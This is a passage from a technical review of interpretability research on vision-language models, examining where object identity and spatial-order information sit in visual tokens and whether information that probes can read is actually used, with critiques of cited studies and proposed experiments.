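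To rule out guessing, the researchers made a copy of each photograph with the object removed and the gap inpainted. Their three models often guessed, naming the missing object 27% to 45% of the time when asked to list the objects in these copies. The researchers kept an object only if all three models recognised it in the original and none did in the copy, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs.

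The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the researchers replaced tokens with an average, much as Neo and colleagues did.

| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens (%) | Correct box (%) | Object named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3 | 58.1 |
| Object tokens | 8 | 5.9 | 19.4 |
| Object tokens except the outermost layer | 3 | 31.7 | 55.3 |
| Object tokens and a one-token border | 14 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
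| Highest-ranked by integrated gradients | 8 | 15.8 | 44.0 |
| Random tokens | 8 | 35.1 | 56.6 |
| Register tokens | 1 | 35.1 | 59.5 |

This is good evidence that the information needed for both tasks lies at or very near the object. Much of that information is also repeated within the object, since the model found and named it almost as well when only an outer ring of its tokens was left (third row).

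The newer InternVL-3.5 lost even more accuracy on boxes, falling from 72.6% to 11.3%. Each object has tokens in both the small version of the picture and the enlarged tiles. Removing the object's tokens from only the small version lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, removing them from only the tiles lowered it by 6.6, and removing them from both lowered it by 50.1. Either view alone is nearly enough for naming, so the two seem redundant for that task, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe them as working together rather than as redundant.

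### Does the arrangement inside the object matter?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied randomly chosen object tokens into the ring of background around the object. The models' boxes grew to match the enlarged area, even though the copying put parts of the object in nonsensical places, such as eyes below a mouth. The researchers concluded that the models use "containerization", meaning that object tokens mark out an area and their arrangement inside it hardly matters.

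They supported this by shuffling the tokens within each object, but the result depends on the model.

| Correct boxes (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All visual tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Shuffling within the object did not reduce the smaller LLaVA model's accuracy and reduced the larger one's only slightly, but InternVL, the most accurate of the three models, lost almost half its accuracy. The claim that arrangement hardly matters therefore holds only for the two LLaVA models.

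One possible reason is that InternVL's boxes are more precise to begin with. A token at the edge of the dog can encode how far the dog extends into that token's patch, and shuffling moves the token into the dog's interior. LLaVA's boxes may be too rough to depend on this detail. Another possible reason is that shuffling moved tokens between InternVL's small version of the picture and its tiles, which would disrupt more than the arrangement inside one outline. Shuffling only the interior tokens, separately in each view, would show which explanation is right.

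None of this reduced naming accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.4% when the researchers shuffled every visual token. A dog token's vector evidently encodes a dog wherever the token sits in the sequence.

### How the language model recovers position

To draw a box, the language model has to locate the object tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' position classifiers largely failed on the encoder's last layers, but they still worked for the four corners of the picture after the connector. Inside the language model, the classifiers placed tokens near the ends of rows more accurately than others, so the model may detect where each row of patches ends and use that to rebuild the grid. Accuracy peaked at layer 7 in InternVL, at layer 12 in one LLaVA model and at layer 13 in the other, though the paper's main text and appendix differ on which LLaVA model is which.

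Attention knockout shows in which layers other tokens take information from the object tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention to the object tokens from every token after the image, four layers at a time. Performance fell most when they blocked early to middle layers in LLaVA and middle to late layers in InternVL. Neo and colleagues blocked attention only from the last token to the object tokens and the tokens bordering them. LLaVA-1.5's performance fell most, to 82% of its original level, when they blocked layers 15 to 24. The results are compatible if the question tokens take information from the object tokens in early layers and the last token does so in later ones.

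Even when Neo and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the object in all layers, the model kept 67% of its performance, so much of the information can reach the answer indirectly. They ruled out one indirect route, through the last visual tokens, where Basu and colleagues had suggested that models summarise a picture. Cutting off these tokens, the bottom row of patches, from all the others had no effect.

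Schaumlöffel and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry the information. They used 50 pairs of photographs, each with an intact version and a copy with the object inpainted out. They copied one head's output at the prompt tokens from the intact run into the run on the inpainted copy, then measured how much this raised the probability the model gave the correct answer. The heads that mattered were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. Naming and locating used largely different heads, sharing only two of the top ten in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But switching off the heads that mattered most for naming also impaired locating, which suggests that the model identifies the object before working out its extent.

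### How an encoder marks patches as one object

If the dog's tokens act as a group, something has to mark them as belonging together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches show the same object. Their best probe takes the activations x and y of the two patches and computes

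p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

σ turns the score into a probability, and W₁ and W₂ reduce each activation to a short list of numbers. The probe multiplies the two lists to test whether the patches agree. A linear probe does worse because it can only add separate scores for the two patches.

Most pairs of patches show different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on the encoder DINOv2-Large and 82.9% on CLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, an encoder with a different training objective, so this grouping depends on training and not just on the transformer design.

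*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds an effect of distance that doesn't show in these averages. The further apart two patches of the same object are, the less likely the probe is to group them, and the decline follows the same curve for large and small objects. Beyond a certain distance the probability levels off, and the remaining signal tracks the object's class. A large dog's nose and tail may therefore be no more strongly bound to each other than to a second dog elsewhere in the image. The signal stays at the object's own tokens, but it indicates which patches are near each other and what class they belong to better than it indicates which patches make up one whole object.

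### Left, right and the strips between

The evidence changes for questions about the order of objects. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) began *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* with pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column. The model had to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Qwen2-VL-7B turns each picture into a grid of 12 by 12 visual tokens, and each square covers a block of two by two.

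Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the squares' tokens to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. They then applied the probes to the background tokens, which they had not used in training. The probes also classified tokens above and below the left-hand square as "left", so the map of predictions showed three vertical strips instead of three squares. When the squares were in a column, the strips were horizontal. The strips also appeared when the background was a real photograph.

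A probe can't show that the model uses the strips, so the researchers exchanged tokens between two pictures. For example, the first picture might show red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second blue, green and red. The researchers replaced the tokens of the red square on the left of the first picture with those of the red square on the right of the second. They also replaced the tokens of the blue square on the right of the first picture with those of the blue square on the left of the second. Every place in the first picture keeps its colour, and only any mark of "left" or "right" that the encoder has added to the tokens changes. If the model relies on that mark, it will now treat red as the right-hand square and answer "blue" when asked what is left of green.

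Swapping only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer. Swapping them together with the tokens for the strips of background above and below them did, both at the language model's input and in layers up to about 24 of its 28. So information about the squares' order doesn't seem to be confined to the squares' own tokens.

Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the centre of a picture, and the background tokens with those of a blank picture. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% (chance is 33%). With these altered inputs, exchanging the squares' tokens alone did flip the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. Apparently, the language model can work out the order itself as a backup, and it stores the result at the objects' own tokens.

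### What the strips contain

Exchanging the strips replaced far more of the picture than exchanging the squares. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the two strips are each four tokens wide and twelve high, so together they contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain 8. Exchanging the strips left only the middle third of the picture in place, so it isn't surprising that the answer changed. The comparison is somewhat fairer for Gemma-3-4B, where the strips are only as wide as the squares and together cover 96 of 256 tokens. Exchanging only the background within the strips, and leaving the squares alone, would be a better test of the background's role.

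It is also unclear whether the strips hold information about the squares. In Gemma's encoder, the strips are present at layer 0, before attention has moved information between patches. There, the probe gives background tokens in a strip an average probability of 0.90 for the matching label, compared with 0.20 elsewhere. These tokens can't yet contain information about the square above them, but they share a code for their column with the square's tokens, and the probe has learned to use that code.

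In Qwen2-VL-7B, the strips are absent at layer 0 and form over the next five to ten layers, so attention does create them in this model. Even so, a background token could represent "left part of the picture" without representing "below the leftmost square".

Cui and colleagues tested whether the squares' own tokens encode the squares' order or only their location. They shifted the row sideways so that the same place held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in another. A probe trained on both layouts could tell the two cases apart, with an average accuracy over the two layouts of at least 98% at layers 10, 15 and 20 of the encoder in both models. The squares' tokens therefore contain the order of the squares as well as their location. The researchers did not report the same test for the background tokens, where it would matter most for the strips.

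The result for the strips doesn't hold in every model either. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging them had an effect only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where exchanging the objects' tokens alone worked after the encoder's information had been removed. Pixtral-12B seems to compute order mostly in its language model. It answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

### Amplifying the sense of order

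Cui and colleagues tested whether the same signal matters in ordinary photographs, using questions about COCO pictures that two small models had answered wrongly. They multiplied the probes' learned directions by a strength between 1 and 15 and added them to every visual token. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's wrong answers and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%.

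Those figures use whichever strength worked best for each question. With one strength for all questions, the probe directions still did better, correcting 27% and 43% of failures, compared with 8% and 13% for the random ones. These percentages count only failures, so they leave out correct answers that the change made wrong. When the researchers applied a strength of 6 to every question, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because almost a fifth of its correct answers became wrong.

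The result provides little evidence about where the information is. As Cui and colleagues write the formula, every visual token receives the same addition, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right does not change. The improvement must come from some less direct effect on how the language model uses the tokens. Repeating the test with the addition only at object tokens, and then only at background tokens, would show which the effect depends on.

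### Influential tokens outside the target

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, make the broadest claim that an object's information does not stay at its own positions. They measured how well CLIP matched a photograph to a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Using activation patching on noisy copies, they restored one token in one layer at a time and measured how much of the match returned. They compared each token's recovery with the overlap score between its patch and the box around the target. Across 100 examples, the correlation was only 0.062. In one example they cite, a token recovered 0.718 of the match although its overlap score was 0.049.

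That example doesn't show what it seems to, because an overlap score compares one small patch with a whole box. If a patch lies entirely inside a box with the area of n patches, they share one patch and together cover n, so

overlap score = 1/n

A patch inside a box of 20 patches can score at most 0.05, and for the example dog, with its 36 patches, the maximum is 0.028. A patch would score 0.049 if it lay wholly inside a box of about 20 patches, or half inside a box of about 10, so the influential token may be on the target. Kumar S and colleagues also mention several highly ranked tokens with a score of zero, which is better evidence because a patch with no overlap is outside the box.

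Within a single photograph, this scaling doesn't affect the correlation, because it divides every patch's score by the same constant. Pooling photographs with boxes of different sizes does distort the correlation. Suppose one photograph has a box of 4 patches and another has a box of 144, each on a grid of 576, and that every patch inside a box has a causal effect of 1 and every patch outside has none. The correlation is 1 within each photograph. But patches inside the small box score 0.25, while those inside the large one score 0.007, almost the same as the 0 for patches outside, so the pooled correlation is only 0.30. Kumar S and colleagues don't specify whether they pooled their photographs.

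The correlation can also be low when all the influential tokens are inside the box. If CLIP recognised the example dog entirely from one patch on its nose, the correlation within that photograph would be 0.16, because the other 35 dog patches would have no effect. A simple fix would be to record what fraction of each patch lies inside the box, then compare the average effect inside and outside the box for each photograph.

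The same measure gave similarly low correlations in larger models. Excluding a model that the researchers ran only once, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 with one kind of damage to the picture and from −0.02 to 0.05 with blur. The low values are consistent, but the results table includes a negative value for a ratio of two set sizes, which is impossible, so the calculations need checking.

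Some of the effect outside the box could be real. Noise over a whole photograph destroys information about the entire scene, and register tokens, which lie in the background, seem to store such information. Restoring one of them might recover much of the match. The researchers could test this by checking whether their influential background tokens have unusually long activation vectors.

### How far the findings agree

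If CLIP needs a dozen patches to recognise a dog, restoring any one of them recovers almost nothing, while removing all twelve severely impairs recognition. The same happens in the earlier example of a model that needs both of its dog-detecting cells. Neo and colleagues' large losses and Kumar S and colleagues' weak correlation can therefore both be accurate.

The conflict with Cui and colleagues arises mostly because the studies measured different information. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using photographs of pairs of household objects. Replacing one object's tokens with an average lowered the accuracy of its bounding box from 84.5% to 19.6%. But the model's accuracy at identifying how the two objects were arranged fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, about the same as after replacing an equal number of random tokens (95.4%). Also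 replacing a one-token border around the object lowered this accuracy to 89.7%.

Differences between models can't explain this gap, because both questions used the same model, photographs and tokens. But the gap doesn't prove that the model stored the missing object's position in the background. In a photograph of two objects side by side, the position of the remaining one often indicates where the other must be. The patch of average tokens may also have stood out, so that the model could treat it as the missing object.

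Information about order also moves to the words of the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patching the text tokens in every layer so that they carried different information from the image tokens. In object recognition tasks, the answer followed the image tokens for 100% of synthetic pictures and 97% of natural ones. In spatial relation tasks, the information passed from the image tokens to the text tokens in the intermediate layers, and the last token read it from the text tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) narrows this down to the words that name the objects. Exchanging activations at those words shifted the model's spatial answers, while exchanging them at the same number of other words had little effect.

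The models also differ. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all of LLaVA's visual tokens, each vector kept any position information the encoder had given it, but the model's bounding boxes were almost always wrong. LLaVA must therefore rely heavily on a token's place in the sequence. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues changed the vectors without moving the tokens, and the model's answers changed to match.

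This may also explain why Schaumlöffel and colleagues could hardly read position from CLIP's last layers, while Cui and colleagues could read it almost perfectly from other encoders with probes. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since picking one of 24 rows is much harder than telling left, middle and right apart.

The evidence suggests that an object's identity is stored at the object's own tokens and within about one patch of them, at least until later tokens attend to it. Information about the object's position relative to other objects is less confined to those tokens, but no one has yet shown that background tokens store information about the object rather than a set of coordinates.

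### An experiment that would decide

Repeating Cui and colleagues' exchange with smaller token sets could settle this last point. It would need a model that is good at both naming and ordering, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B is unsuitable because it scored 24.8% on Liu and colleagues' four-choice questions, which is no better than guessing.

One photograph would show a dog, a chair and a cat from left to right on a plain lawn, and a second would show the same scene with the dog and cat swapped. The objects should be small and far apart, so that their strips leave plenty of background uncovered. As with the coloured squares, the researcher would move the dog's vectors from the second photograph to the dog's place in the first, do the same for the cat, and then ask which animal is to the left of the chair. If the moved vectors carry the order, the answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

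The researcher would run this exchange on three sets of tokens: the animals' own tokens, an equal number of background tokens from the same columns, and the tokens at those same background positions in a photograph of the empty lawn.

| What changes the answer | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The animals' tokens alone | Order stays at the objects' own positions |
| Background from the photograph with animals, but not from the empty lawn | The background holds information about the animals |
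| Background from either photograph, equally often | The background supplies coordinates and holds nothing about the animals |
| Only the animals' tokens and the background together | Either set is enough to preserve the original answer |

The same token sets can test where the model encodes an animal's identity. The researcher would take a third photograph, with a fox exactly where the dog was, copy its vectors into the matching positions, and ask the model to name the animals. Suppose copying the animal's own tokens changes "dog" to "fox" and copying the background tokens doesn't. If copying the background from the photograph with animals still changes the answer about order, then in the same model, identity stays at the object's positions while order spreads beyond them.

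## Is information that can be read also used?

A probe may read information that the rest of the network ignores. Cui and colleagues' probes could read left, middle and right from strips of background, so the researchers had to exchange tokens between pictures to find out whether the model used the strips.

It is reasonable to expect a network to use the information a probe finds, for two reasons, though neither is proof. First, training adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers, so the activations seem unlikely to hold information that doesn't help produce those answers. This is a guess about training, and researchers have tested it. Second, later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does, so they could read whatever the probe reads, but this doesn't show that they do.

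### Training a network that has no use for the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using the networks' activations for other sentences.

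For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the tense information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data.

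The rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. A second experiment avoids this problem. The networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks retained less information about it. A network with spare capacity can therefore carry information about a property through its layers because nothing in training removes it.

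Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more meaningful than a successful one. Relying on a failed probe is also risky, because the object tokens in the counting transformers affected the answer even where linear probes could barely read the count.

### Deleting the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use more directly by deleting a readable property and checking whether the network's behaviour changed. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe to read a property, erased the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. This erasure works like the subtraction Saini and colleagues applied to visual tokens.

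BERT's output layer then predicts the word from what is left of the activation. Erasing any part of an activation may cause damage, so the researchers also erased the same number of random directions as a control. Before anything was erased, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) | Words correct after deleting the property (%) |
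|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Deleting information about coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than the random deletion did. Probes could also read phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not lower accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because the deletion removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a random deletion of that size lowered accuracy almost as much.

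In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which made the task unusually easy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries after all.

The researchers also deleted properties from one layer at a time. When the word was visible, probes read coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but deleting it did the most damage in layer 11. When the word was hidden, deletion did the most damage around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read the property accurately only towards the last layers. A heatmap of probe accuracy would not show that layer 3 mattered.

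A deletion can also miss information, because it removes only what linear probes can find, and the property may survive in another form. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. A deletion can remove too much as well. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, deleting "dog" may also delete "grass", and the damage could come from losing either one.

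### Models that do worse than their own encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of their image encoders. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point, and a second has four lettered points, one of which corresponds to it. For the direct readout, they compared the patch vector at the marked point with the vector at each lettered point and chose the most similar, which required no training. They also gave the full model a blank image to see how it answered from the question alone. The table shows results for models built on the encoder DINOv2.

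| Task | Direct readout (%) | Full model (%) | Full model, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across views or lighting | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match a body or object part | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match an art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

The readouts generally still worked after the visual tokens had passed through the connector and most of the language model, so the information wasn't lost. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, which supports their conclusion that the language model was failing to use the information it received.

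The comparison favours the direct readout, however, because the researcher specifies exactly which patches to compare. The full model has to find the dots, match each to its letter, compare them and give a valid reply. It scored 17.0% on the first task, below the 25% expected by chance with four options, which may mean that some of its replies weren't valid choices. *Blinded by Language* reports that models score 10–15% below their own vision backbones on tasks such as object recognition, and attributes this partly to formatting errors and failures to follow instructions. It also reports that the models do better than their backbones at counting and understanding relations.

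Language models sometimes use visual information well. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes three models with CLIP encoders in which the language model could largely make up for weakened visual representations. But the gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses also appears outside multiple-choice questions. In both models that *CueClash* (2026) examined with linear probes, the activations contained much more information about the picture than the maps the models drew.

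### Estimating how many errors had the evidence

Suppose a model is shown a red traffic light and says it is green. Its activations may have lacked the correct colour, or they may have contained it without producing the right answer. *Encoded but Unused* estimates how often the second happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, and each question listed the 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes the model could choose from.

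Their probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to every visual token inside a box that annotators drew around the object. It then scores token i in layer l as

s(l, i) = share of competing words that rank below the correct word

Each word has several spellings, such as "red" and "Red", and the probe uses the best-ranked spelling of the correct word. If "red" ranks above every spelling of nine other colours but below every spelling of the tenth, the score is 0.9. The score compares only colours, so a comma can rank first without affecting it. This avoids the problem Saini and colleagues found with punctuation in late layers.

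VELens averages these scores over the tokens in the box to get one number S(l) per layer, then combines the L layers:

p = σ(w₁S(1) + w₂S(2) + … + w_L S(L) + b)

The probe learns its weights from objects that annotators have marked as having or lacking the value. In the most accurate version, each value has its own weights, so "red" and "wood" can depend on different layers. A second probe tests for evidence of the object itself, and the researchers count an answer's evidence as encoded only if both probes give positive results.

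Accuracy here is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best combination scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. It used VELens for the colour, material or shape, but its object probe measured how much the object's name in the question attended to the box. Using VELens for both the property and the object scored 0.94 for LLaVA and 0.90 for Qwen. Ordinary linear probes read some properties almost as well as VELens, scoring 0.92 on colour in Qwen compared with 0.94.

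The probes found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of the questions that LLaVA answered wrongly and 70.0% of those that Qwen did.

### Allowing for the probe's mistakes

The probe can give false negatives and false positives, so the researchers derived limits on the true share. They ran the probe on two altered versions of each photograph, one that partly hid the object with noise and one that highlighted it by blurring its surroundings.

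Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, so 1 − μ is the share in which it was missing. The probe's failures include missed evidence as well as correct reports that there was none. The total rate of failure is therefore at least as large as the part due to missing evidence:

share with nothing found ≥ (1 − μ) × rate of finding nothing when evidence is missing

Nobody knows the last rate, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers assume that it is at least as high as the rate of finding nothing after they hide the object. Putting that measured rate in its place and rearranging gives

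μ ≥ 1 − (nothing found in the original) / (nothing found after hiding)

If the probe finds nothing in 20% of the original errors and in 80% after hiding, the lower bound is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

The upper bound starts from the cases where the probe finds evidence. They include all its correct detections, so their share is at least μ times the detection rate when evidence is present. The researchers assume that this detection rate is at least as high as the rate after highlighting, which gives

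μ ≤ (evidence found in the original) / (evidence found after highlighting)

If those rates are 80% and 90%, the upper bound is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89.

The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These imply that, after the object was partly hidden, the probe found no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. The upper bound is not very informative, because highlighting barely changed how often the probe found evidence in LLaVA.

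### What the estimate depends on

The two assumptions about rates are together called probe dominance. If probe dominance fails, the bounds can be wrong. Suppose that the evidence was encoded in 60% of errors and that the probe found it every time. In the other 40%, the activations identify the object but not its colour. The probe passes half of these by relying on the object's usual colour, such as red for a fire engine, and finds nothing in the other half, which is 20% of all errors. With noise, which also hides the object's identity, the probe finds nothing in 80% of all errors. The formula again gives a lower bound of 0.75, although the true share is 0.60.

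The researchers partly guarded against this by choosing a noise level that left the objects recognisable, although stronger noise would have raised the lower bound. When they increased the noise to its maximum in LLaVA's pictures, the probe's detection rate fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, so the probe can't have been accepting correct answers regardless of the picture. But this drop doesn't rule out guesses based on the object's identity, since strong noise destroys that too.

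The probe also doesn't require the correct colour to rank first. If "green" ranks first and the correct colour, "red", ranks second at every token and layer, "red" still scores about 0.9 in each layer and might pass. Running the probe on the model's wrong answers would show how often it finds evidence for both the correct colour and the wrong one.

The closed lists of answers create another difficulty. The researchers shortened them by merging the annotators' labels, so "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" both became "triangular". A model that answers "round" for an octagonal sign therefore counts as wrong, although its list contained no accurate option. With an open question, the model could also make different errors, and the probe would not have a short list of alternatives to compare.

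The annotators' box gives the probe the object's location, which the model doesn't get. If the model looks at the wrong object, the error still counts as a failure to use encoded evidence. The box can also make the estimate too low, because Neo and colleagues found that tokens just outside an object also hold information about it.

Combining all the layers raises a further problem because, in Qwen, evidence for colours and objects became much easier to read near the end of the network. Few layers then remain in which the last token can draw on the visual tokens. The colour and object evidence must have existed earlier in some form, but perhaps not one the model could use in time.

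Finally, a model can use the evidence and still make an error. The red in the traffic light could have raised the score for "red" while something else raised "green" even more. The definition in *Encoded but Unused* also counts evidence that the model used unsuccessfully, so the word "unused" in the title is stronger than what the paper measured.

### Raising attention to the object

The researchers tested their diagnosis by making the question's tokens attend more to the object's box. In every layer, they added 2 to these attention scores before softmax, which multiplies the box's weights by about 7.4 before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. At this strength, the change made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong.

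The change corrected 25.2% of errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of errors where they hadn't. This difference supports the idea that the probes identify errors the model could avoid with the information it already has. But objects with readable colours might also be larger or clearer, which would make errors about them easier to correct by any means. Comparing objects of the same size and clarity would help separate these explanations, as would raising attention to a different region of equal size.

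Most of the errors with evidence remained uncorrected, perhaps because increasing attention is a crude fix or because some of the evidence wasn't usable. The method also needs someone to supply the box. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the model's own deep-layer attention to choose which regions to highlight, and improved accuracy in models from four families without any training. These improvements, like the amplified sense of order in Cui and colleagues' experiments, show that a changed model can do better, but they don't establish which activations the unchanged model relies on.

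### A readable count that barely moves the answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) combined probes with exchanged activations in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 138 of the 197 normal pictures right but only 6 of the edited ones, and usually gave the familiar number for both.

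The researchers trained probes at each layer to read the count from the question's last token. In 49.8% of the answers that followed the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%. In the larger 7B model, the figure was 62.5%.

They then copied the last token's activation from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards the edited count. Copying it at the last layer transfers the edit's whole effect, which was 0.301 on their scale. Copying it at layer 26 moved the answer by 0.067 (22% of that effect), and at layer 27 by 0.223 (74%). Copying it at any one of layers 4 to 10 had almost no effect.

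Nearly all of the jump came from the attention step in layer 27, which brings in information from other positions. The count that probes could read at the last token in earlier layers therefore had much less influence than the information that arrived there later. One reason may be that the exchange changed only the last token. The visual tokens still encoded a two-legged ostrich, so later attention could bring in information from them and override the copied count. Exchanging the visual tokens too would test this.

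Correct answers don't prove that a model used the picture either. Zhou and colleagues gradually blurred the pictures in RePOPE, a relabelled version of the POPE questions about objects, until no outlines were visible. About half of the models' answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90% of those were correct.

### Testing one cell of a map

A researcher can test whether a model uses a particular cell by running the model on two photographs that differ only in the property in question. For example, a probe might read "red" from a token on a red traffic light at layer 12, while the model answers "green". The second photograph is identical except that the light is green. The researcher copies that token's layer-12 activation from the second run into the first and measures the logit difference between "red" and "green".

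Suppose the difference is −1 before the exchange. If it falls to −3, the cell was supporting "red" and something else outweighed it. If it stays at −1, the cell's colour made no difference in this run. To check that the effect comes from the colour and not from the exchange itself, the researcher can copy the activation from another photograph of a red light, which should leave the difference nearly unchanged. The researcher can also exchange only the direction that the probe reads, but the result is convincing only if exchanging the whole cell has a similar effect.

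If the score doesn't change, the reason may be that neighbouring tokens contain the same colour. To test this, the researcher exchanges all the other tokens on the light, first without the chosen cell and then with it. The difference between the two results shows what the cell contributes when its neighbours can't replace it. If that difference is also zero, the cell is unused for this question and photograph, unless something other than its neighbours can replace it.

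The same activation may matter for another question, such as whether the cars should stop, so anyone who claims the cell is unused for a set of questions has to test those questions. Testing more pairs of photographs would show whether the result holds beyond one traffic light. A visual token's activation in the last layer can't affect the answer, so there is no need to test it.
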